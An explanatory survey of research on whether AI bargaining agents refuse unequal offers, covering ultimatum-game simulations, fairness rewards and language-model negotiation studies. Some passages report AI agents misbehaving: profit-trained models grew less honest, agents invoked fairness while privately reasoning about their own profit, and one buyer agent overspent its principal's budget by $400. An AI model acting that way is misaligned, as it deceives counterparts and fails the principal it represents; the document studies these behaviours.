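The rule fits these results surprisingly well. With a low offer of 45 percent, the required discount factor equals the agents' actual discount factor, so refusing and accepting are worth the same, and the outcomes were about evenly divided. The outcomes were also about even in another test, where the low offer was 30 percent and the discount factor was 0.6, again exactly the required value. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the proposers in these pairs did not always give way after one refusal.

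The pairs reached these outcomes in two stages. First, they dropped combinations that produced no deal, and responders stopped demanding 80 percent. Then the remaining pairs moved towards either the low offer or the equal split. A responder receiving 30 percent sometimes tried demanding half. If the proposer raised its offer, both earned steadily from equal splits and kept to them. If it didn't, the responder earned nothing and went back to accepting 30 percent.

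Some responders received half but would have accepted 30 percent. They had no immediate reason to become stricter, because demanding half would have earned them the same amount. But eventually the proposer tried a lower offer, found that the responder accepted it, and kept offering less.

By the end of training, nearly every round ended in a deal. The responders that demanded half would have refused an offer of 30 percent, but they seldom received one. A low refusal rate between trained agents therefore doesn't show that they would accept a low offer.

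Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximizing long-run reward is enough to explain fair behavior in people. It did produce equal splits in the simulations, but people also refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. Maximizing long-run reward can explain those refusals only if people carry over habits from repeated dealings, which the simulations don't test.

The result also depends on what the proposer can observe. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tried a version in which the proposer knew only its own last offer, not the responder's last demand. When both agents learned from payoff alone, they settled on the low offer. This makes sense because a proposer that can't see the responder's demand can't learn to raise its offer when the demand rises.

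### Reputation

An agent that bargains with a different partner each time can still benefit from refusing an offer if later partners find out. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) studies this in a simulated population where higher-earning strategies spread, either because others copy them or because their users have more offspring.

The simplest version of the game has only a low and a high offer. Suppose everyone offers and demands the high amount. A player who becomes willing to accept the low amount loses nothing, because nobody is offering it. The number of such players can therefore grow by chance. Once there are enough of them, players who make low offers earn more than the rest and take over. Without information about past behavior, the population always ends up making and accepting low offers.

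Nowak and colleagues then assumed that proposers sometimes learn that a responder is lenient and offer that player less. Leniency then lowers a responder's payoff, even among generous proposers. However small the reduction in offers, the population can end up with everyone making and demanding high offers. The result depends on the starting mix of strategies, but random changes in strategy favor high offers and demands in the long run.

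The same happened when players could choose any offer and any minimum they would accept. Without information, offers and minimums both fell close to zero. With information, a proposer offered the smaller of its usual amount and the lowest offer it knew the responder had accepted. Fair offers then evolved, even though the same two players never had to meet twice. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) similarly found in *Reward and punishment* that reputation could produce fairness but the ability to punish alone could not.

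This suggests that a history of accepting low offers could reduce an AI agent's later payoffs if other agents can look it up. An agent trained in separate, anonymous games would have no chance to learn that.

### Why responders may be slow to accept

Refusals can also survive without reputation, because responders have little opportunity to learn that refusing is a mistake. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) simulated large populations of proposers and responders dividing 40 units. At the start, every offer from 1 to 40 was equally common, as was every minimum a responder would accept. Strategies that earned more than average then became more common.

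A responder that refuses offers of 4 units out of 40 loses payoff only when a proposer offers 4. At first, many responders refuse such offers, so proposers learn to offer more. Low offers then become rare, so the responders that would refuse them almost never lose payoff that way, and very little pushes them towards accepting.

Q-learning has the same feature, because an agent updates a Q-value only when it takes that action in that state. The responder that needed nine refusals before it switched to accepting low offers would need about 9,000 rounds if a low offer came once every thousand rounds.

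Gale and colleagues added noise by assuming that a fraction of each population mistook the ultimatum game for some other game and chose at random. The outcome depended on which population was noisier.

| Noise among responders compared with proposers | Usual offer out of 40 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 times lower | 2 or 3 | 5–7.5% |
| Equal | 7 | 17.5% |
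| 10 times higher | 9 | 22.5% |

They expect more noise among responders because responders lose less from their mistakes. A responder who wrongly refuses $1 out of $10 loses $1, but a proposer whose offer of $1 is refused may lose the $8 it could have kept by offering $2. Proposers therefore have a much stronger reason to learn the game properly.

This seems to contradict Nowak's finding that low offers win when there is no reputation. One likely reason is that new strategies appear differently in the two models. New players in Nowak's population differ only slightly from their parents, while confused responders in Gale's are as likely to demand 30 units as 3. Strict responders therefore keep reappearing in Gale's population even when selection works against them, which is partly why refusals survive.

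The model also explains only part of what people do. Its proposers end up offering a little over 20 percent, while people typically offer around 40 percent. Gale and colleagues suggest that people start the game with habits from everyday bargaining, where the two sides usually have more equal power.

### Putting fairness into the reward

Developers who want an agent to refuse unequal offers can include fairness in its reward instead of relying on reputation or slow learning.

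In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind subtracted the Fehr-Schmidt penalties for inequality from each agent's reward. Because the agents earned rewards at different moments, they compared running averages of recent earnings instead of single payments. Their games involved maintaining and harvesting a shared resource, but the same method would work in the ultimatum game, where players divide a sum. For example, an agent with an envy parameter of 1 would learn to refuse $2 out of $10 even in a single game with a stranger.

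Zhang and colleagues instead gave each agent two Q-tables, one for money and one for fairness. The agent received a fixed fairness reward only when both players earned the same amount. To choose an action, it combined the two tables, weighting fairness by *w* and money by 1 − *w*.

As fairness gained weight, responders became more lenient and then strict again, although we might expect them to become steadily stricter. The table shows the results for a fairness reward of 0.2 and possible offers of 30, 50 and 80 percent.

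| Weight on fairness | What proposers offered | What responders demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Mostly half | Mostly half |
| 0.5 | Half | More often 30% than half |
| 0.8 | Half | Mostly half |

At a low weight, money still mainly determines what proposers offer. If a responder becomes willing to accept 30 percent, the proposer lowers its offer, so the responder has to keep rejecting low offers. At a medium weight, the proposer offers half regardless of what the responder demands. It offers less only when it picks an action at random, and the responder then has to either accept the low offer or lose the deal.

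If the responder accepts 30 percent, it earns 0.3 in money and no fairness reward, so it scores 0.3 × (1 − *w*). If it refuses, both players get nothing, which counts as equal, so it receives the fairness reward and scores 0.2 × *w*. Accepting therefore scores higher when *w* is below 0.6. This rough calculation leaves out future rewards, but it agrees with the results, since responders were lenient when *w* was 0.5 and strict when it was 0.8.

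Zhang and colleagues call the lenient responders "forgiving" and compare them to people who overlook an occasional unfair offer. The comparison is reasonable, but the leniency has little effect in this model because proposers offer half anyway.

The fairness reward is seriously flawed because it treats an impasse as perfectly fair. When fairness had nearly all the weight, responders demanded 30, 50 and 80 percent about equally often. Those demanding 80 percent rejected equal splits and lost nothing, because they earned the full fairness reward when both sides got zero. A developer who rewarded an agent only for equal outcomes could end up with one that has no incentive to reach a deal.

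Giving the fairness objective only to the responder can be enough to produce an equal split. In the version where the proposer was rewarded only for money and observed only its own last offer, a strong enough fairness objective in the responder moved both players from the low offer to an equal split. The proposer changed its offer because low offers no longer earned it anything.

### Strict AI agents among people

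In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents with fixed behavior could make a human population fairer. In their model, 100 simulated people offer either 10 or 50 percent, and another 100 either accept any offer or demand half. People tend to copy others in the same role who earn more. The researchers then added AI proposers that always offer half, or AI responders that always demand it.

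AI responders had a much larger effect than AI proposers. When earnings had little influence on whom people copied, one AI responder was enough to make both the human proposers and the human responders fair. One AI proposer made the human proposers fair but only some of the human responders. When people almost always copied higher earners, it took about 58 AI responders to make both groups fair, and AI proposers had no effect by themselves.

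An AI responder that refuses 10 percent makes low offers less profitable, so people have a reason to offer more. An AI proposer gives half to everyone, including people who would have accepted 10 percent, so nobody gains by becoming stricter about which offers they accept. AI proposers were still useful alongside AI responders. For example, 20 responders and 38 proposers worked as well as 58 responders.

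Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that do reward strictness, offering half to people who demand it and 10 percent to everyone else. Only about eight of these agents were needed when people almost always copied higher earners. However, in the model these agents know in advance what each person will accept, which a real agent could only estimate.

*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) describes an earlier model in which rewarding strictness can go wrong. Its AI agents could similarly estimate the smallest share each person would accept and offer exactly that much. Sometimes the simulated people became fair, sometimes they stayed selfish, and sometimes they learned to demand so much that they refused all offers from one another and made deals only with the AI agents. The last outcome disappeared when the AI agents were equally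 likely to accept or refuse an offer of half.

In both models, people follow a simple copying rule, and neither model tests how real people react when an AI agent rejects their offer. Song's model also lets people copy the AI agents as they would other people, which may exaggerate the agents' influence. It leaves out the cost of running the agents, including the money their principals would give up each time an agent refused an offer.

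### Language models trained for bargaining profit

The same kind of reward can make a language model a tougher bargainer. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to buy and sell cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. If they had no deal after the last round, both got nothing.

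The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus. For each scenario, the researchers ran 16 negotiations, ranked them by reward, and adjusted the model to make its behavior in the more profitable ones more likely. They used two versions of this procedure and trained the buyer alone, the seller alone, or one model that played both roles.

Training one side moved prices sharply in its favor. Suppose a bag of rice is worth $1 to the seller and $2 to the buyer. In the situation it had trained for, the trained buyer paid about 45 cents less than the untrained one, and the trained seller got 35 to 47 cents more, depending on the procedure. But the buyer's average gain rose by only 34 to 37 cents, which suggests it also lost some deals by holding out for a lower price.

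One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer would have done better to refuse and get nothing. An agent that accepts too readily may therefore accept a loss, which is a more basic problem than accepting an unfair share of a gain.

The trained agents also became less honest. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even to the agent's own disadvantage). Ratings fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller. The reward neither encouraged nor discouraged lying. The ratings depend on GPT-5.2's judgment, although it was given both sides' true reservation prices.

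When a single model learned both roles and then played against itself, prices favored the seller instead of dividing the surplus equally, and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. Every trade in the experiment would have benefited both sides, so each failed negotiation wasted the whole surplus. Total gains fell by up to 14 percent of the available surplus. In one setting, the seller gained 15 cents for every dollar of surplus while the buyer lost 22 cents.

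We would expect this if both agents had learned to hold out for a better price. A trained agent profits against an untrained one because the other side gives way, as the proposer does in the $2 example when it raises its offer to $5. If neither side gives way, both lose the deal. This doesn't explain why the seller came out ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. A more capable model might learn to recognize when the other side won't move and settle before the last round.

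## Do AI agents walk away from lopsided deals in longer negotiations?

AI agents reject many offers in longer negotiations, but mostly to ask for more. In two recent experiments where both sides could gain from a deal, the agents reached a deal over 90% of the time, sometimes with one side getting only about a tenth of the combined gain. A much larger competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had far more failed negotiations, but its results don't show that unequal terms caused them.

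### What refusing means when an agent can make a counter-offer

In the van sale, the selling agent asked for $9,900 and said the price was final. If the buying agent can make a counteroffer, it might reject $9,900 and offer $9,200. Its principal loses nothing from this refusal unless the talks later fail, and could save several hundred dollars.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how much a player who cares only about money should hold out for. Two players take turns making offers, with no fixed last round, and delay reduces the value of the sum. Suppose each refusal reduces it by 10 percent, and let *x* be the share that a player can get when it is that player's turn to offer. A player who refuses makes the next offer, but the sum is then only 0.9 times as large, so refusing is worth 0.9*x*. The proposer has to offer that much and keeps the rest:

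*x* = 1 − 0.9*x*, so *x* = 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.53

The responder gets the other 47 percent and refuses anything lower, even though neither player minds inequality. A responder that insists on nearly half in this game may therefore be just as selfish as one that accepts a single cent in the ultimatum game.

A known deadline turns the last offer into an ultimatum game. If an agent refuses unequal offers out of fairness, that should be clearest in its response to this offer.

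A refusal in a long negotiation can mean several things:

- The agent would be worse off with the deal than without it, for example if it had to pay $10,200 for a van worth $10,000 to its principal.
- The agent would gain from the deal but hopes for a better offer.
- The agent lets the talks end even though the last offer would have left it better off.

In a longer negotiation, an agent gives up a gain for good only if it lets the talks end without a deal, which has the same effect as refusing an offer in the ultimatum game. Even then, the agent may have been bluffing or may have misunderstood the offer.

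Agents also often can't tell how unequal a deal is, because they don't know the other side's reservation price.

In 2024, Federico Bianchi and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models that included an ultimatum game with several turns, in which a responder could answer a low offer with a counteroffer. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite NegotiationArena as evidence that models bargained in much the same way whatever the situation. Bianchi's team tested models that are now long out of date, and later experiments are much larger.

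### The MIT competition

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations with one another. (The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give slightly higher totals for that version: 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.)

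Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organizers told the model to act as if it knew nothing about negotiation and to rely on the participant's advice. They also kept the randomness of its replies low. Differences between agents should therefore come mostly from their instructions.

In a preliminary round, the agents bargained over the price of a used table. Participants then saw how their agents had done and revised their instructions. The final round had three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role.

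| Scenario | Negotiations | Ended in a deal (%) | Range across agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | 64,262 | 75 | 9–96 |
| Used chair | 38,612 | 68 | 40–86 |
| Employment contract | 38,612 | 69 | 44–84 |
| Rental contract | 38,612 | 63 | 39–87 |

Between a quarter and more than a third of the negotiations ended without a deal. In the price negotiations, an agent that reached no deal scored zero, but it could still trade with a used-furniture store at a stated price. In the contract negotiations, each side got 500 points if there was no deal and could earn up to 3,500 if there was one.

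These impasses were usually wasteful. The two sides of an employment deal earned an average of about 4,290 points combined. Neither side could earn more than 3,500, so even the most lopsided split of that total would have left the other side with almost 800, more than the 500 points for an impasse. If a contract of roughly this total value was on offer, agents that failed to agree were not avoiding a worse result. But they may also have failed to find such a contract, because each contract covered several issues and the two sides had different priorities.

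To see which instructions worked, Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. A set could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a random fifth of the instructions by hand, and their scores agreed fairly well with the model's.

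Warmer agents reached more deals in all four scenarios. An agent whose instructions scored 10 points higher for warmth earned about 22 more points on average in the employment negotiation and about 45 more in the rental negotiation. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, such an agent earned about 7 fewer points in the employment negotiation and 18 fewer in the rental one. Warmer agents earned more overall because they had fewer impasses.

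Warmth and dominance scores together explain about 1 percent or less of the variation in points, so they are of little use for predicting any single negotiation. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how much they encouraged compromise.

Dominant agents got better prices for the chair. Vaccaro and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between dominance and reaching a deal in any of the four scenarios, so their estimates don't support their claim that dominance made impasses more likely. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations ended without a deal more often.

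### Did the agents reject the terms or the manner?

In a negotiation competition between AI agents, one participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use "ruthless tactics" and said that fairness did not matter, "only winning". Other agents routinely walked away from it, according to MIT Sloan's press release about the competition, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The agent reached so many impasses that it struggled to earn much for itself.

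The title of the press release implies that the other agents objected to how they were treated. They could also have walked away because the ruthless agent's prices were bad or never improved. An agent told to care only about winning is likely to both speak harshly and ask for too much, so we can't tell from its results which one made the others leave. The ruthless agent may also have refused reasonable offers itself.

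Warm agents earned less per deal, which is some evidence that they reached more deals by offering better terms rather than by using kinder words. Alternatively, a warm manner may have saved some difficult negotiations that would otherwise have failed. If those deals produced only small gains, they would lower the average gain per deal even if warm agents offered the same terms as everyone else.

The dominance scores don't settle the question either, because they reflect both an agent's manner and the terms it seeks. GPT-4.5's scoring instructions described dominance as being forceful, but also gave examples such as making ambitious first offers and using outside alternatives as leverage.

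The agents hardly seemed to mind bad terms once they had a deal. After each negotiation, they filled in a questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, the result and the process. Their ratings of the other side after a deal averaged about 5.7 in every scenario and typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, even though the terms varied widely. If the agents resented lopsided deals, we would expect much lower ratings after them, so the ratings seem mainly to reflect whether the agents reached a deal at all.

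Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", is some evidence that manner matters. Its instructions said to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. MIT Sloan reports that it reached deals effectively and also claimed a lot of value for itself. An agent can apparently pursue its own interests hard without driving others away, at least if it is friendly. But this is a single agent, and we would need to compare its offers with those of "The Art of the Deal" to know whether friendliness made the difference.

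To test directly whether wording affects agents' decisions, researchers could write two versions of a negotiation with the same sequence of prices, one with friendly messages and the other with threats and insults. If agents reject the hostile version more often, they are responding to the wording. The researchers could then keep the friendly wording and make the prices worse to see how much price matters.

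Liang and Xu ran part of such a test by having agents exchange only numbers, without messages. This changed how the agents divided the gain. When two copies of GPT-5-mini negotiated, the buyer's share rose from 42 percent with messages to 51 percent without them. But the agents could make different offers in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show how they would react to identical terms.

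Even if the agents in the competition did react to manner, we couldn't conclude that AI agents in general won't tolerate ruthlessness. All of them used the same small model, and each followed a strategy that a person had written. Some of these strategies told the agent when to walk away, so an agent that left the talks may have been following instructions.

### Why high demands do not always end the talks

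Asking for a large share doesn't necessarily drive the other side away. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the model that made the highest opening demands was also among the best at reaching deals.

Five models from 2025 took part: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Each played as buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Both sides could see the product's past prices, but neither knew the other's reservation price. The seller named the first price, and the agents then took turns for up to ten rounds, though either side could quit. They made formal offers separately from their messages so that the terms of any deal were clear.

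For 400 of the products, a deal could benefit both sides. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up an average of 55 percent of its remaining possible gain each round. At that rate, a seller that would accept as little as $100 and opened at $300 would next ask for $190. o3 reached a deal in 95.6 percent of these negotiations and captured 77 percent of the surplus.

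Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller, at 43 percent per round. It captured 73 percent of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate of any seller, at 91.7 percent. This suggests that sellers lose more deals by conceding slowly than by asking for a lot at the start, although five models are too few to be sure.

Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, yet it had the lowest deal rate, at 86.4 percent, and ended its negotiations after the fewest rounds. It failed to reach a deal more often on cheaper products, where there was usually less surplus to divide. An agent can concede too much in one negotiation and give up too early in the next, so a high refusal rate isn't a reliable sign that it bargains hard.

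*LLM Rationalis?* compares concessions by people and by four language models. It describes each series of offers with an S-shaped curve, in which concessions start slowly, speed up, then slow down again. One measure tracks when the concessions happen, including whether they come in a sudden burst, and another tracks how rigid the negotiator is. The experiments covered conversations and numbers-only bargaining, with and without market information, and varied which side had more power.

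People adjusted their offers to the situation and to what they learned about the other side. The language models tended to start at one extreme of the range where a deal was possible and aim for a fixed point, however strong their position was. An agent like this could turn down a reasonable offer because the offer falls short of its target. A person in a weak position might accept the same offer, knowing a better one is unlikely.

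Frequent refusals can also mean that the proposer is bargaining well. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people, several language models and a set of Bayesian agents played the same three-player trading game. The Bayesian agents were programs that estimate the chances of different outcomes and update those estimates as they learn more. They made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they gained the most overall. Language models made more conservative proposals and did about as well as people.

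A demanding proposal can earn more on average than a cautious one even if other players reject it more often, as in the ultimatum game. Players may have rejected the Bayesian agents' proposals because they wanted a better trade, rather than because they thought the proposals were unfair.

### Accepting a loss

An agent that knows its limit and keeps to it can refuse a loss without any sense of fairness. Bergemann and colleagues set the buyer's reservation price below the seller's for the remaining 200 products in their tournament, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off than walking away.

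Agents rarely accepted losing deals in the negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues. Buyers accepted a loss in at most 0.4 percent of these negotiations, and sellers in 0 to 2.3 percent. When both sides could gain, fewer than 1 percent of negotiations ended in a loss for either role. These results are milder than the paper's introduction, which says that leading models accept losing deals and fail to walk away when they should. The instructions to calculate their gain before every decision and never accept a loss probably helped agents avoid bad deals.

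Most of the losses came from negotiations in which o3 was the buyer. Of those that should have failed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.3 percent across all five buyers, exactly a fifth of 11.5, so it never sold at a loss to the other four. If it had been tested only against weaker opponents, GPT-4.1 would have seemed to protect its principal reliably.

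Liang and Xu found much more frequent losses in older models. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiated the order size and the total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. The agents had ten rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

The full study includes 9,840 negotiations. In the main experiment, nine models negotiated with copies of themselves 2,160 times and reached agreement in 98.9 percent of those negotiations.

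| Models | Agreements (%) | Agreements that lost money for one side (%) | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 0.6 | 2.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 19.2 | 2.75 |

Every agent had instructions to reject a contract that would lose it money. Most of the mistakes were buyers paying more than they could expect to earn. For example, a buyer with low demand might order 60 units for $2,700 but sell only about 40 of them, for $2,400. The buyer has to estimate its sales to recognize the loss. Sellers, who only have to check whether the payment covers their costs, made fewer mistakes.

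GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the MIT competition, had the worst results in Liang and Xu's experiment, where 36.2 percent of its agreements lost money for one side. The MIT scenarios were different and probably required easier calculations. Even so, if a model often fails to detect a loss, its refusals in the competition are unlikely to have come from careful judgments about unequal gains.

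The agents in the experiment reached agreement almost 99 percent of the time, but they took three rounds on average, so they usually turned down a couple of offers first. Liang and Xu calculate that players following the theoretical solution would need only 1.25 rounds.

Even when the agents eventually agree, these refusals can reduce the value of the deal by delaying it. If each extra round reduces the value by 10 percent, agreeing in round three instead of round one loses 19 percent of it. At 30 percent per round, the loss is 51 percent. Liang and Xu gave the agents discount factors to represent such losses, but a real exchange between two AI agents may take only seconds, in which case the loss from a few extra rounds might be close to zero.

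### Accepting a small share of a gain

An agent that can avoid losses may still accept very unequal gains. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash received only 11.6 percent of the surplus on average when it bought from o3. Many people would refuse a share that small in the ultimatum game. But Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't know o3's reservation price, so it couldn't tell how unequal the deals were. The result shows weak bargaining, but it is little evidence of whether the model would tolerate a division it knew to be unfair. It is also hard to compare with the one-shot experiments, in which models usually know the total.

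Liang and Xu's agents had more information. Both sides knew the resale price, the production cost and the two possible levels of demand, so a seller could estimate how much the buyer would gain. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiated, they always reached an agreement, and the buyer still took 91 percent of the total gain on average. The seller settled for about 9 percent, even though it could have rejected the offer and made a counteroffer.

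In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a person accepts a final offer of 9 percent only if their envy parameter, α, is at most about 0.11. Most people in the population Fehr and Schmidt assume have a much higher value. The comparison is rough because the seller couldn't be certain about demand, and a buyer with high demand could pretend it was low. Still, this is probably the clearest evidence that a capable model can accept a very unequal deal after a real chance to bargain.

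Other models divided the gain more equally. Buyers took 54 percent of it on average when Gemini 3 Pro negotiated with itself and 38 percent when GPT-5.2 did. Qwen3-Max also kept more as a seller when it faced other models, getting 34 percent against GPT-5.2 and 21 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. Its 9 percent share against a copy of itself therefore reflects how both sides bargained and isn't a fixed minimum that it would accept.

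Across all nine models, the average split was closer to equal than theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, theory predicted that buyers would get about 13 percent of the gain, but they got 40 percent. When delay hurt the seller more, theory predicted about 91 percent for buyers, but they got 71 percent.

A dislike of inequality could explain this pattern, but so could a habit of settling near the middle. The agents may also have been unable to work out how much their stronger position was worth. Liang and Xu found other signs that the agents relied on rules of thumb. For instance, sellers that made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, halfway between high and low demand, instead of designing an offer that would reveal which kind of buyer they faced.

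The agents' statements about fairness don't help much in choosing between these explanations, because an agent that rejects a price as "unfair" may just be using an argument that it expects to work. Liang and Xu used a language model to compare the agents' messages with their private reasoning, and it identified cases in which agents appealed to fairness while privately reasoning about their own profit. How often this happened depended on the developer of the agent's model and on whether the agent was buying or selling.

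How the agents answer a final offer would be better evidence, but few negotiations lasted that long. Only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model failed, all because they reached the ten-round limit. Based on the agreement rates, 23 of these failures involved the three older models, which also made most of the mistakes about profit. Researchers could start the same agents in round ten with a single offer and vary the share it gives them from 5 to 50 percent. An agent that refused a profitable offer would then be choosing to give up money.

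## What happens when one agent is more capable or better informed?

An agent can object to an unequal split only if it can tell that the split is unequal. In most sales it can't, because it knows what the deal is worth to its own principal but not what the other side gains. A more capable opponent can therefore take most of the surplus without provoking a refusal, and the principal may not notice either. Telling each agent what the other side gains doesn't reliably make deals fairer, because each can also use that information to work out how much to demand.

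### What the buyer can see

Suppose a desk is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40, so the surplus is $60. At a price of $90, the seller gains $50 and the buyer gains $10, or 17 percent of the surplus.

In the Fehr-Schmidt model, a buyer who knows the seller's cost accepts this price only if its envy parameter, α, is 0.25 or lower. A buyer who doesn't know the cost sees only its own $10 gain. If the seller's cost were $80, the same price would split the surplus equally, but the uninformed buyer couldn't tell the two cases apart.

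The buyer could estimate the seller's cost. If it knows costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 and $100, it can assume that a seller asking $90 has a cost between $20 and $90, which averages $55. The seller would then gain $35 on average. But a buyer that refused because of this estimate would also turn down fair offers from sellers with high costs. People, too, refuse less often when they don't know the total amount being divided.

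### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bargained over real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Its Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The employees' agents then bargained for a week without consulting them.

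Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Many items sold in more than one market, so Anthropic could compare what the same item fetched with different agents. An Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. (Anthropic warns that the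 price gaps may overstate the difference in bargaining skill if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.)

The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

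These averages could hide real complaints. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku seller who charged too little and a Haiku buyer who paid too much would move the average in opposite directions. But the participants' satisfaction ratings, which don't have this problem, also showed no statistically significant difference.

Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time, and the sample is small, so the ranking doesn't show whether people noticed the difference. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

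Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices or the chance of a sale. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. So tougher instructions may not make up for having a weaker model, at least in a friendly market among colleagues.

### What a weaker agent can cost its principal

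Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarizes *The Automated but Risky Game*, an earlier study of unequal agents by Jiaxin Pei, Sandy Pentland and others. In the study's simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

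The buyer's loss looks much smaller than the seller's partly because it is a percentage of the price, while the seller's is a percentage of the gain. In the desk sale, a price 2 percent higher would cost the buyer $1.80, which is 18 percent of its $10 gain. A small percentage difference in price can therefore mean a large difference in how the two sides divide the surplus.

Some losses came from exceeding the buyer's budget, not from how the agents divided a gain. In one negotiation, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent paid $900, which was below the usual price but $400 over budget.

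A more capable opponent can also expose weaknesses that would otherwise stay hidden, as o3 did with GPT-4.1 in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

An agent may also know too little about the person it represents. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel to Project Deal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. After chatting with each person for about five minutes, an agent traded books on that person's behalf. Participants also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

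The agent and its principal agreed on which book was better for 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, not because they traded badly. When it reran the markets with other models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

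An agent with the wrong idea of its principal's tastes can accept a poor swap or refuse a good one, however well it bargains.

### When both sides know the surplus

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models bargained when they had different amounts of information about the same sale. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In the main experiments, each model bargained with a copy of itself.

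Every seller knew its own cost and every buyer its own value. Both also knew that costs and values were equally likely to fall anywhere from 20 to 100. The researchers then varied what else they knew:

- With the least information, the agents learned nothing more.
- With coarse information, they learned that a price existed at which both would gain.
- With full information, they saw both the cost and the value.

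The agents took turns for up to two, four or six messages, and whoever had the last message could only accept or refuse. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. Each model played 15 different sales twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer starting.

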